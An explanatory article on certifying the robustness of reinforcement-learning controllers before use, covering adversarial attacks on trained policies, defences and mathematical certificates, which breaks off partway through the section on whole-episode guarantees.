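# Reinforcement learning in safety-critical systems and the case for certifying robustness before use

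## Learned controllers, robustness and the two meanings of certification

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trial and error. It tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Researchers and companies have used the method, or proposed using it, to control cars, walking robots, aircraft, power grids and medicine doses, where a wrong action can injure people. Researchers have shown that small changes to a controller's inputs can make it act badly, and many of them argue for certifying a learned controller's robustness before it is used.

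Mathematicians use "certificate" to mean a proof about the controller, while regulators use "certification" to mean a decision about a product.

### A car that keeps its lane

Lane keeping is a convenient example. In *CRLLK*, Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a lane-keeping controller by reinforcement learning and demonstrated it in the real world. The version below is simpler than theirs, and its numbers are made up.

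The *state* is the car's situation at one moment: its distance from the centre of the lane, its heading and its speed. The *action* is what the controller does next, which here is to steer one degree left, go straight or steer one degree right. After each action the simulator calculates a *reward*, subtracting the square of the distance from the centre, a little more for turning the wheel, and a lot if the car leaves the lane. The *policy* is the trained rule, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to an action. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard formulation, in which a policy may also choose randomly among actions, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, counting distant rewards for less than immediate ones.

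The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the expected total future reward from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the camera reports that the car is 30 cm to the right of the centre. The network computes Q-values of −4.0 for steering left, −4.3 for going straight and −9.0 for steering right. The policy chooses the action with the highest Q-value, so the car steers left. Now suppose the car is in the same place, but the camera misplaces the lane marking and reports 25 cm. The network computes −3.9 for left and −3.7 for straight, so the car goes straight. The Q-values of the two actions were close enough for a 5 cm sensor error to change which was higher.

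One such decision has almost no effect. But the policy may decide ten times a second, and each action changes the next observation, which engineers call a closed loop. At 90 km/h, a car pointing one degree off the direction of the road moves sideways by about 44 cm every second. A car 1.8 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has 85 cm to spare on each side, so it crosses the line in about two seconds, or twenty decisions.

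### What a perturbation set can describe

The five-centimetre error could have been ordinary sensor noise, or somebody could have chosen it to make the car act badly. Two other kinds of failure involve no sensor error. The real car may behave differently from the simulated one, for example because its tyres grip less, or the car may meet a situation that never came up in training.

A claim about robustness needs to state the range of changes it covers, usually called a *perturbation set*. The most common set allows each number in the observation to change by at most a small amount ε. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses this set to limit a simulated attacker, which picks changes to cause unsafe actions over several steps. If ε is 5 cm in the lane example, the set around a reading of 30 cm contains every reading from 25 to 35 cm.

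Sensor noise fits this description well if it has a known maximum. If large errors are rare but possible, the set can contain most of the noise but not all. Deliberate attacks fit only if the attacker keeps to the limit, which a real attacker need not do. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur, criticises research on attacks against computer vision for often staying with such small bounded changes, while practical disturbances come from rain, fog or people altering the scene. A stripe of paint on the road, for example, changes a few thousand pixels by a large amount rather than every pixel by a little.

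Accounting for the gap between simulation and reality requires a range of physical conditions instead of a range of readings. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, vary sensor noise, delay and drift together when they test controllers for a paper machine. GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, add noise to the policy's actions as well as its observations, and use the noisy actions as a substitute for changed physics. This saves them from building a new simulator, but random jitter in the steering is a poor model of a tyre that always grips less than expected. Any such range also covers only the quantities that somebody thought to vary.

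A perturbation set covers only situations that someone thought of. Engineers who anticipate snow, for example, can train and test for it. *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges* (2025) presents lane-keeping controllers for snow-covered roads and measures their distance from the lane centre on 50 random routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. If engineers have not anticipated snow, a guarantee for markings that appear 5 cm out of place does not help on a road with no visible markings.

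### A proof about a policy, and a decision about a product

A *robustness certificate* is a mathematical guarantee that a policy's action, or its total reward, stays within bounds for every input in a perturbation set. In the lane example, no certificate can guarantee that the policy steers left for every reading within ±5 cm, because that range runs from 25 to 35 cm and the policy goes straight at 25 cm. A certificate for ±2 cm might exist. Researchers can compute these guarantees for neural networks in several ways, all of which get harder as the network grows.

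Robustness is also narrower than safety. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes safety, which means keeping the controller from actions that lead to bad or catastrophic outcomes, from robustness, which means reliable performance when the model of the world is uncertain or someone interferes. A policy that steers left whatever the camera reports would earn a perfect robustness certificate for its actions but would still drive off the road.

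Some recent work uses "certification" to mean a weaker, statistical guarantee. Jang and colleagues argue that learned controllers are rarely used in safety-critical industrial processes because operators have no sound criterion for deploying them. Their program tests a trained policy under simulated stress, estimates the chance that it is unsafe, and returns one of three answers: deploy, do not deploy, or abstain and leave the plant to a conventional controller. It guarantees that at most 10% of policies will both receive a "deploy" answer and fail in more than 5% of test scenarios. In simulations of a paper machine and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the policies that the program deployed were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival method.

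That guarantee holds only for scenarios drawn from a mixture that the operator declares in advance, here 70% ordinary and 30% stressed. It also requires that the new policy come from the same population as the policies used for calibration. Training fifty policies and submitting the best one is sensible engineering practice, but it breaks this second condition, and Jang and colleagues list this kind of selection among the violations. GS and colleagues likewise bound how often a policy fails under random noise. Neither method provides a guarantee that covers every input.

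*Regulatory certification* is a finding by an authority, or a body it has accredited, that a product meets the rules and may go into use. *Science of Safe AI* names the US Federal Aviation Administration as a certifying body for control systems and the Food and Drug Administration as one for healthcare. This certification covers the whole product, including its brakes, sensors and instructions for use, and the learned policy may be a small part of that.

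A product can have a mathematical proof of robustness without regulatory approval, and the reverse is also possible. A policy that has only driven a simulated car can have a flawless robustness proof for ±2 cm without any authority having looked at it. Regulators traditionally judge medical products on clinical trials and statistics, so a device can be approved even though nobody has proved anything about its response to every input in a set.

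Regulators rely heavily on two documents. The first declares the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the maker intends the system to work, such as motorways in dry weather at up to 110 km/h. GS and colleagues borrow this phrase to mean the levels of artificial noise at which a policy passed their tests. A policy can tolerate a great deal of noise in a simulator without its maker having declared whether it may drive at night.

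The second document is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, describes its own as a formal explanation of how a developer determines that its system is safe enough to drive on public roads without a human driver. The company decides whether to release each software version through an internal process with set acceptance criteria, and it presents its crash statistics as a later check. A robustness certificate could be one piece of evidence in a safety case, but the case would also need an argument that the perturbation set matches the conditions on the road.

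### The argument for certifying before use

The case for requiring a robustness certificate before use rests on four premises:

1. In a closed loop, errors compound. *(Empirical.)*
2. When these controllers fail, people get hurt. *(Empirical.)*
3. New attacks break defences that their designers tested only against known attacks. *(Empirical.)*
4. Testing cannot show that a failure rate is very low. *(Mathematical, except that how low the rate must be, and how many tests a developer can afford, are empirical.)*

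The conclusion is that developers should prove robustness before use, since testing will not settle the matter.

The first premise is true of some loops and false of others. Suppose bad steering adds up to 2 cm to the car's offset at each decision, and the loop multiplies the existing offset by a factor *a*. If *a* is 0.8, the car recovers a fifth of its offset each time, and the offset never exceeds 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 cm. If *a* is 1.1, the same small errors can add up to more than a metre after twenty decisions. Only measuring or analysing the particular system shows whether its feedback reduces errors or amplifies them.

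An attack that misleads a driving system's neural network may not affect the car, because the software around the network also helps control it. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) describes attacks on complete driving systems in CARLA, using printed patterns designed to mislead the network. On one road, the patterns made the network aim left, but the car did not steer left because fixed rules in the rest of the software supplied the steering command.

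The harm a failure causes varies greatly between uses. Imrie and colleagues write that unsafe actions can have serious consequences in driving, healthcare and robotics, which is plausible, but they do not measure any harm. In *DEPLOY-RL*, the "safety constraints" on the paper machine keep the paper's weight and moisture close to target, so a breach produces poor-quality paper. The second premise therefore needs evidence for each product, beyond the label "safety-critical".

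For the third premise, *Science of Safe AI* reports workshop participants' view that AI systems often fail against previously unseen attacks, even when they do well against known ones. This is expert opinion, and experiments that attack defended policies are better evidence.

### How far testing can reach

The fourth premise rests on a short calculation known as the rule of three. Suppose a controller fails in each trial with an unknown probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95% upper bound on *p*, look for the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

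(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

If the lane-keeping car completes 1,000 independent test drives without leaving its lane, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 1,000 drives. At that rate, 10,000 cars each making two such drives a day could leave their lanes about 60 times daily. Drug-safety specialists use the same calculation to bound the rate of side effects that no trial participant has shown, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

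*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research institute RAND, does the calculation for deaths on American roads, where human drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

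Waymo has since come close to that distance. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which the company says is still too little for a statistically significant result on fatalities. That distance is ample for more common harms. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. So the fourth premise is right about deaths but much weaker for injuries, for which Kalra and Paddock thought a few million miles would be enough. Waymo's cars drove these miles after the company had decided to let them drive without anyone at the wheel, so the results could not have informed that first decision.

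The rule also depends on conditions that real testing often fails to meet. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace the same formula in ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that arise when a driving function works as built but is not good enough for the situation. They point out that the formula assumes independent events, a constant failure rate, and test routes that cover the relevant scenarios. If a failure occurs, engineers cannot keep driving until the average looks better, because that raises the chance of passing a bad system. Waymo's total pools many software releases, so it is not a test of one unchanging driver. Random testing also gives little protection against an attacker who searches for inputs that cause failure, because a controller that fails on one input in a billion will probably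 pass any random test of practical size.

Whether testing is practical also depends on the failure rate a developer will accept. GS and colleagues give 90% confidence and a 5% acceptable failure probability as examples. A policy meets that standard by completing 45 consecutive episodes without a failure, which would take an afternoon in a simulator. Testing becomes impractical only when the acceptable rate is very low.

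Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, because the premises show that testing leaves a gap but not that a robustness certificate fills it. A proof for ±5 cm does not give a death rate per mile, because it does not show how often the real error exceeds 5 cm or what the car does then. Delay can also cause harm. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That comparison assumes we already know the cars are slightly safer, and the mileage figures show that this is very hard to know in advance for deaths.

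## Attacks that defeat trained policies

The claim that new attacks break old defences rests mainly on experiments in simulators. Since 2017, researchers have trained policies for video games, simulated robots and the board game Go, frozen them, and searched for inputs that make them fail.

### Changes too small to see

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked policies they had trained with three algorithms to play four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. Each policy's input was the last four frames of the game, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1.

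Their attack, which they took from research on image recognition, needs a single step. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether more or less brightness would push the policy away from the action it currently favours. The attacker then changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in that direction:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓJ)

Here η is the change to the image, J measures how far the policy's output is from its original choice, and ∇ₓJ gives the effect of each pixel on J. With ε at only 0.001, the attack cut the score by half or more in many combinations of game and algorithm.

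Such small changes work because their effects add up across the 28,224 pixel values in the four frames. In a linear network whose weights were all the same size, crafted changes would all push the output the same way. Random changes would mostly cancel, leaving a push about √28,224 = 168 times smaller. Real networks are not linear, and the measured gap is smaller. In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song (2017) found crafted changes about ten times as effective as random noise.

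A change of 0.001 is also too small to store in an ordinary image file. Eight-bit images store brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so converting the altered frame to that format removes the change. An attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the software, after the camera has recorded them.

Huang and colleagues also tried changing a few pixels by a large amount, which did more damage for the same total change. In Pong, this attack added a false ball below the real one. Attackers did not need access to the target network, because changes calculated on a different policy for the same game were less effective but still lowered scores considerably in most games. The researchers suggested that paint on a road might confuse a lane-following policy in the same way.

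### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave these attacks a general definition. Their *state-adversarial decision process* keeps the usual states, actions and rewards, and adds a perturbation set B(s) for each state and an attacker, ν. Each step then runs as follows:

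1. The system is in state s.
2. The attacker picks a false reading ν(s) from B(s).
3. The policy chooses an action a from the false reading.
4. The system moves to a new state, which depends on the action a and the true state s.

In the lane-keeping example, the car is 30 cm right of centre, the attacker reports 25 cm, and the policy goes straight. The car is still 30 cm off, and the attacker can lie again at the next decision.

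Zhang and colleagues proved that this change removes a property of ordinary decision processes, which always have a best policy that never chooses at random. Under attack, a policy that sometimes acts at random can beat every policy that does not. There may also be no single policy that is best from every starting state, so a designer may have to decide which starting states matter most.

### Training an attacker

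A second paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), used reinforcement learning to find the worst attacker. Once the policy is fixed, the attacker can treat the policy and the robot together as one environment. The attacker observes the true state, chooses a false reading as its action, and receives the negative of the policy's reward. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so the algorithm that trained the policy can also train the attacker. The attacker does not need the policy's weights, but it must run the policy many times with altered readings.

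The learned attacker was tested on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot that earns reward mainly by moving forward. The policy scored 5,687 when undisturbed, 5,261 with random noise of up to 0.15 on each normalised reading, and 268 under the strongest attack from the 2020 paper. Under the learned attacker it scored −872, because the robot moved in the wrong direction.

Neural networks are only part of what makes policies vulnerable to attack. In a small grid world, Zhang and colleagues stored the policy as an exact table instead of a neural network. An attacker who could misreport the agent's position by one square still repeatedly sent it into a trap. A policy that remembered its earlier observations and moves avoided almost all of the harm.

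In a problem as small as the grid, the method finds the true worst case. For a robot, the attacker is a neural network and may miss better attacks. A policy that scores poorly under attack is therefore vulnerable, but one that scores well may still be vulnerable to attacks this attacker missed, which is why some researchers want certificates of robustness.

### Training defences and the attackers that followed

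The obvious defence is *adversarial training*, or attacking the policy while it learns, but its simple form did badly in the 2020 experiments. An ordinary policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, scored 3,168 without an attack and 733 under the strongest attack tested. A policy that was attacked during half of its training steps scored 174 without an attack.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a penalty for abrupt changes of action instead:

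training loss = usual loss + κ × Σₛ max D(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), where the maximum is over all ŝ in B(s)

D measures how much the policy's action changes when the reading changes from s to ŝ, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. For a policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value, a similar penalty keeps the best action's Q-value above the others for every reading in the set. In the lane example, it would widen the narrow gap between the Q-values for steering left and going straight.

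A theorem in the 2020 paper supports this penalty by bounding how much an attacker can lower the expected total reward. The loss is at most α times the largest change in the policy's action probabilities, where α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest single reward and γ is the discount factor for later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, α is 19,802, but the total reward cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if those probabilities change by less than about half a percentage point, so it rarely provides a useful guarantee.

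The penalty helped a great deal. The defended Hopper scored 3,523 undisturbed and 1,403 under attack. In Pong, when the attack changed each pixel by up to 1/255, the defended policy won every point, while the ordinary policy lost them all. But the penalty can also reduce performance, because a policy can satisfy it by responding less to its sensors. With the largest κ in the 2021 experiments, Hopper's undisturbed score fell to 1,436.

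In 2021, learned attackers lowered the scores of defended policies. On Ant, the penalised policy scored 3,412 against the strongest earlier attack but only 2,511 against a learned attacker. Zhang and colleagues then alternated between training the policy and training a learned attacker. Combined with memory and the penalty, this raised Ant's worst score under attack to 3,765, compared with 5,359 without an attack.

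In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) tested each policy against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier work had typically used 30 to 200. They found that settings that made an attacker strong against one defence often made it weak against another, so a small set of attackers can easily miss a policy's weakness.

Their own defence, Advis, first calculates the range of actions an attacker could make the policy take. It then reweights ordinary training runs to estimate the score if the policy always took the worst of those actions, and trains the policy to raise that estimate. The table gives the average score without an attack and then under the strongest attacker.

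| Simulated robot | Advis (2026) | Penalty for abrupt changes (2020) | Alternating training (2021), without memory or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,781 → 4,111 | 4,903 → 3,796 | 5,401 → 343 |
| Hopper | 2,600 → 1,569 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 3,261 → 869 |
| Walker2d | 4,627 → 2,155 | 6,129 → 401 | 6,132 → 222 |

Under attack, the best defended policies keep 86% of their score on HalfCheetah, 60% on Hopper and 47% on Walker2d. On Hopper and Walker2d, they also start from a lower undisturbed score. The version of alternating training in the last column kept 2,170 points on HalfCheetah in 2021, but only 343 in the tests by Andam and colleagues, from almost the same undisturbed score. They retrained it on a newer version of the simulator, so the comparison is not exact, but the drop suggests that the original tests missed strong attackers.

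Even the new figures may overstate how robust the defences are, because Andam and colleagues used the full set of attackers to choose the best settings for each defence and then reported scores against the same attackers.

### Opponents that win by behaving strangely

An attacker can defeat a policy without tampering with its readings, simply by how it acts in front of the policy. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed this in a game between two simulated humanoid robots, in which a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. Both had learned by playing against earlier versions of each other, and the normal blocker won 47% of games. Gleave and colleagues then kept the runner's policy fixed and trained a new blocker against it, using less than 3% as many time steps as the runner's own training. The new blocker won 86% of games without ever standing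 up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To check the cause, the researchers fed the runner a fixed, typical position for its opponent, which in effect blinded it to the blocker. The blind runner won 99% of games against the strange blocker but lost 78% against the normal one, so removing the information is a poor general defence. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games, so strangeness alone was not enough to win.

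Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the strange blocker, which cut that blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. They then trained another blocker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first originally had. The new blocker tripped the runner up, which is closer to ordinary blocking, so the extra training may have removed the runner's original confusion.

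In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried the same approach on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and with enough search it plays far better than any human. The attacker could query the network on any position but could not read its weights.

The first attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. They trained a second attacker against the patched program. This one got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

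This attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough for superhuman play, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million. Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker, so it had found a specific weakness in KataGo without becoming good at Go. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in the middle of the ring attack. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily until it won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network when that network searched 4,096 positions per move. This training used more computing per percentage point of wins than the original attack had, and Wang and colleagues thought that much more adversarial training might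 eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much computing to be practical.

That had not happened by 2024. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues attacked newer networks, after the developers had raised the share of such training games to a few tenths of a percent. One new attacker beat the strongest network of December 2023 in 91% of games by exploiting an unrelated mistake, in which KataGo kept giving away two stones. That attack works less well against deep search. Another attacker used the ring again and won 56% of games against a May 2024 network that examined 65,536 positions per move.

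### Changes to the action or the scene

Worn motors, gusts of wind and simulator errors can make a robot's movement differ from the command. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) modelled this with an attacker who adds a bounded change to each action. Their ordinary Ant policy scored 2,964 undisturbed and −114 under the strongest attack. Their defence, which trains the policy against an estimate of the worst action errors over all future steps, raised these scores to 3,135 and 523. The defended Hopper policy kept much more of its score, falling from 3,413 to 2,575 under attack. Nie, Fu and colleagues used far fewer kinds of attacker than Andam and colleagues, so a wider search might lower these scores too.

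In *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, Wang and Liu (2025) tested attacks that alter the scene before the task begins. In a two-dimensional cooking game where one policy controls two cooks, the attacker could make up to three changes, such as leaving an onion or a dish on an empty counter. In one kitchen, a standard policy's score fell from 400 to 5. Their defence first teaches the policy to act in altered kitchens much as it did in the original one, then continues reinforcement learning in a mixture of both. Their best policy scored 460 in the original kitchen and 206 under attack.

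### From simulators to working systems

The experiments described above all took place in simulators and games, although there are some physical demonstrations, including attacks on real walking robots and a lane-marking attack on a Tesla. Most attacks on observations also assume that someone can rewrite the policy's input at every step. As Gleave and colleagues point out, other drivers and pedestrians can affect a car's camera images only through physically possible actions. Anyone who can rewrite a car's sensor data many times a second may well have simpler ways to make it crash.

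Opponents like those in the running game and Go need no such access during the attack, but they need a copy of the policy to practise on. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then freeze it. Freezing makes the tests meaningful but also gives an attacker a fixed target. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need a copy. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team, learned the ring attack by studying game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that the team did not run.

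Win rates in these games are weak evidence about crash rates, because Go is zero-sum and road users mostly cooperate. A car that always stops for pedestrians can be held up all day by one person standing in the road, but its designers would still want it to stop. Gleave and colleagues chose competitive games partly because even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a cooperative task.

Evidence on sensor noise mostly contradicts the common argument that malicious attackers are irrelevant because unusual natural inputs cause the same failures. Random noise reduced Ant's score by less than a tenth, while a learned attacker using changes of the same size made the robot go backwards. Real sensor errors can be more harmful than random noise, since a GPS receiver may be wrong in the same direction for minutes, but these experiments did not test such errors separately. KataGo also shows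 that a serious weakness may rarely come up by chance. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring before them.

Unusual scenes can also defeat a trained policy without an attacker. When Wang and Liu placed the objects at random in the same kitchen, the standard policy's score fell from 400 to 36. The score of a policy trained to resist small changes in its input values fell from 288 to 48, so that training gave little protection against rearranged objects.

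## Mathematical guarantees for a trained policy

In many of the experiments above, a defended policy failed against the next attack. A robustness certificate provides a guarantee that holds for every input within a specified perturbation set, including inputs no attacker has tried. Researchers calculate certificates either by bounding the network's outputs or by adding random noise to its input and using the statistics of that noise.

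### Carrying bounds through a network

A neural network calculates its output in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. This function is usually ReLU, which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. In *bound propagation*, engineers start with a known range for each input, calculate a range for every unit in the first layer, use those ranges to calculate the second layer's, and continue to the output.

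In the lane-keeping example, the car is 30 cm right of the centre but the camera reports 25 cm. Suppose the camera can be wrong by up to 5 cm, so the true offset x lies between 20 and 30 cm. Suppose also that the network calculates the Q-value for steering left from two units:

h₁ = ReLU(x − 10)

h₂ = ReLU(x − 26)

Q(left) = −2.4 − 0.1h₁ + 0.1h₂

These made-up weights reproduce the earlier Q-values, −4.0 at 30 cm and −3.9 at 25 cm. The lower bound takes three steps:

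1. x − 10 lies between 10 and 20. It is always positive, so h₁ has the same range.
2. x − 26 lies between −6 and 4. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, so h₂ lies between 0 and 4.
3. The lowest Q-value combines the largest h₁ with the smallest h₂, which gives −2.4 − 2.0 + 0 = −4.4.

This bound is valid but too pessimistic. h₁ reaches 20 only when x is 30, and then h₂ is 4. The true minimum is −4.0. The bound is lower because the calculation treated the two units as independent, although both depend on the same reading.

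A tighter method keeps each unit as a formula in x. The only obstacle is the bend in h₂, so the method replaces h₂ with a straight line that never lies above it. For a sum z between a negative limit l and a positive limit u, that line is z × u/(u − l), which here is 0.4(x − 26). Substituting it gives Q(left) ≥ −2.44 − 0.06x, which is −4.24 at x = 30.

Exact methods can certify a network's robustness, but the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it efficiently for every large network. Approximating the network with straight-line bounds is much faster. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020) cites a check of this kind on a network that reads handwritten digits, which took less than 200 milliseconds per image.

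Everett and colleagues used these bounds to choose actions. A certificate for an image classifier usually just shows whether an input error could change the classification, but a controller has to act even when an error could change its decision. Their method, CARRL, works on a trained policy. At each decision, it calculates a guaranteed lower bound on every action's Q-value and takes the action with the highest bound.

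Suppose the Q-value for going straight is −1.9 − 0.12h₁, which also matches the earlier numbers. Steering right is far worse throughout.

| Action | Q-value at the reported 25 cm | Lower bound from ranges | Lower bound from straight lines | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer left | −3.9 | −4.4 | −4.24 | −4.0 |
| Go straight | −3.7 | −4.3 | −4.3 | −4.3 |

The ordinary policy goes straight. CARRL, with its linear bounds, steers left, which is the better action for a car that is really at 30 cm. With the looser bounds it would have gone straight, so tighter bounds can change what the car does.

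CARRL also certifies a limit on how much worse its choice can be than the best action for the true state. This limit is the highest upper bound on any action's Q-value, here −3.1 for going straight at 20 cm, minus the lower bound for the chosen action, −4.24, which gives 1.14. The largest loss that can occur is 0.3, at 20 cm. The certificate is loose mainly because it compares going straight at 20 cm with steering left at 30 cm, and the car cannot be in both places.

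Each sensor can have its own maximum error, which is useful when one input is a position and another is a speed. If the errors follow a normal distribution, which has no maximum, Everett and colleagues suggest using twice the standard deviation, which covers about 95% of readings. But if the errors are independent, a single sensor stays within that range for twenty decisions in a row only 39% of the time.

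In simulations, including one where a vehicle chose among 11 headings to avoid a pedestrian, CARRL recovered much of the performance lost to noise and attacks. But its guarantee concerns the network's Q-values, which are only estimates of future reward. Everett and colleagues assume that training has found the correct values. If the network overrates steering left, the car can still wrongly steer left, even with exact bounds on the network's output. The Q-values also don't account for the harm from false readings at later decisions.

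### Averaging over noise

Bound propagation tends to give looser bounds for deeper networks, because each layer adds approximations. *Randomised smoothing* avoids this by treating the network as a black box. *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the observation and calculates the Q-values. It does this 10,000 times for each decision and chooses the action with the highest average Q-value. These averages change slowly as the observation changes, because the noisy versions of two similar observations largely overlap.

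To calculate a certificate, CROP rescales the averages so that 0 is the lowest possible Q-value and 1 the highest. If the best action has the value q₁ and the runner-up has q₂, the action stays the same for any change to the observation smaller than

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, Φ(1.645) = 0.95 because 95% of a bell curve lies below 1.645 standard deviations above its centre. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns 0.95 back into 1.645. Wu and colleagues prove that a change of size d can move σΦ⁻¹(q) by at most d for any action. An attacker can therefore lower this value by at most d for the first action and raise it by at most d for the second, so reversing their order requires d to be at least half the gap between the two values.

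With σ = 0.1, q₁ = 0.8 and q₂ = 0.4, the inverse values are 0.842 and −0.253, and

r = 0.05 × (0.842 + 0.253) ≈ 0.055

The size of a change here means its Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input. In the Atari experiments described earlier, each observation had 28,224 pixel values. A radius of 0.055 allows a change of 14 of the 255 steps of brightness if the attacker changes only one value, but just a twelfth of a step each if the attacker changes all of them equally. Protecting against a full step in every pixel, the size of the Pong attack in the previous section, would take a radius of 0.66.

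The averages come from a finite sample, so CROP subtracts a margin from q₁ and adds it to q₂. With m samples and a permitted error probability α, the margin is √(ln(1/α)/(2m)). For 10,000 samples and α = 0.05, it is 0.012, which reduces the radius in the example from 0.055 to 0.051. With only 100 samples, the radius would be 0.020. At 10,000 samples per decision, a car that makes ten decisions a second would need 100,000 network evaluations a second, which is easy with a tiny network but takes a lot of computation with a large one.

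The chance of an error also grows with the number of certificates. If each of twenty certificates is right with 95% confidence, independently of the others, the confidence that all twenty are right is 36%. Setting α to 0.001 raises this figure to 98% and increases the margin only to 0.019.

Choosing σ is harder because more noise makes the averages steadier but also blurs the difference between good and bad actions. Wu and colleagues certified policies from nine training methods. In Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road, the robust policies tolerated σ as high as 1.0, while in Pong the best values were between 0.01 and 0.03. The certified radius in Pong rose and fell in a regular rhythm as the ball travelled back and forth, so a policy's safety from attack changes from moment to moment.

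The penalty for abrupt changes of action, described in the previous section, gave the largest radii in Pong. Simple adversarial training did poorly in Freeway, and increasing the noise did not improve its results. Thus, largely the same training methods do well whether policies are tested with certificates or with attacks.

### From one action to a whole episode

A certificate for one action guarantees little about a whole drive. If every action in an episode has a certificate and the environment has no randomness, the attack does not change the episode. But a single uncertified action can lead to states that nobody has checked.

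CROP deals with this by trying every action the attacker could cause at each step and following all the resulting episodes to find the lowest total reward. In Freeway, this guaranteed minimum equalled the score under a real attack for a wide range of attack sizes, so no higher guarantee was possible at those sizes. In Pong, the minimum was above zero only for small attacks.

The number of branches in the search can grow exponentially with episode length. Wu and colleagues searched 200 steps of the Atari games, but only 10 steps of CartPole, a simple task in which a cart balances a pole. The search also needs a simulator that it can rewind, and its result applies to a single starting state.

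Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the total reward directly and let individual actions change. Their policy adds a single sample of noise to each observation, so it needs no extra network evaluations while it runs. Before use, they run it without an attacker for 10,000 episodes and record how often the total reward reaches a chosen threshold. If the probability of reaching it is p, then under any attack with budget ε the probability is at least

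Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

If the policy reaches the threshold in 95% of episodes and the attacker's budget equals σ, the guarantee is Φ(1.645 − 1) = Φ(0.645), or about 74%. It falls to 36% with a budget of 2σ and to 9% with 3σ.

The proof was difficult because an attacker can watch how the noise has affected the episode so far and adjust the next false reading. Standard smoothing proofs do not cover this case, and neither do CROP's bounds based on adding noise to whole episodes. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the worst possible environment, no adaptive attacker can do more damage than one who uses the entire budget to change a single number in the first observation. This reduces the analysis of a long interaction to one shifted bell curve, which gives the formula.

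The budget covers the whole episode. If the change at step t has length εₜ, the attacker must satisfy

√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_T²) ≤ ε

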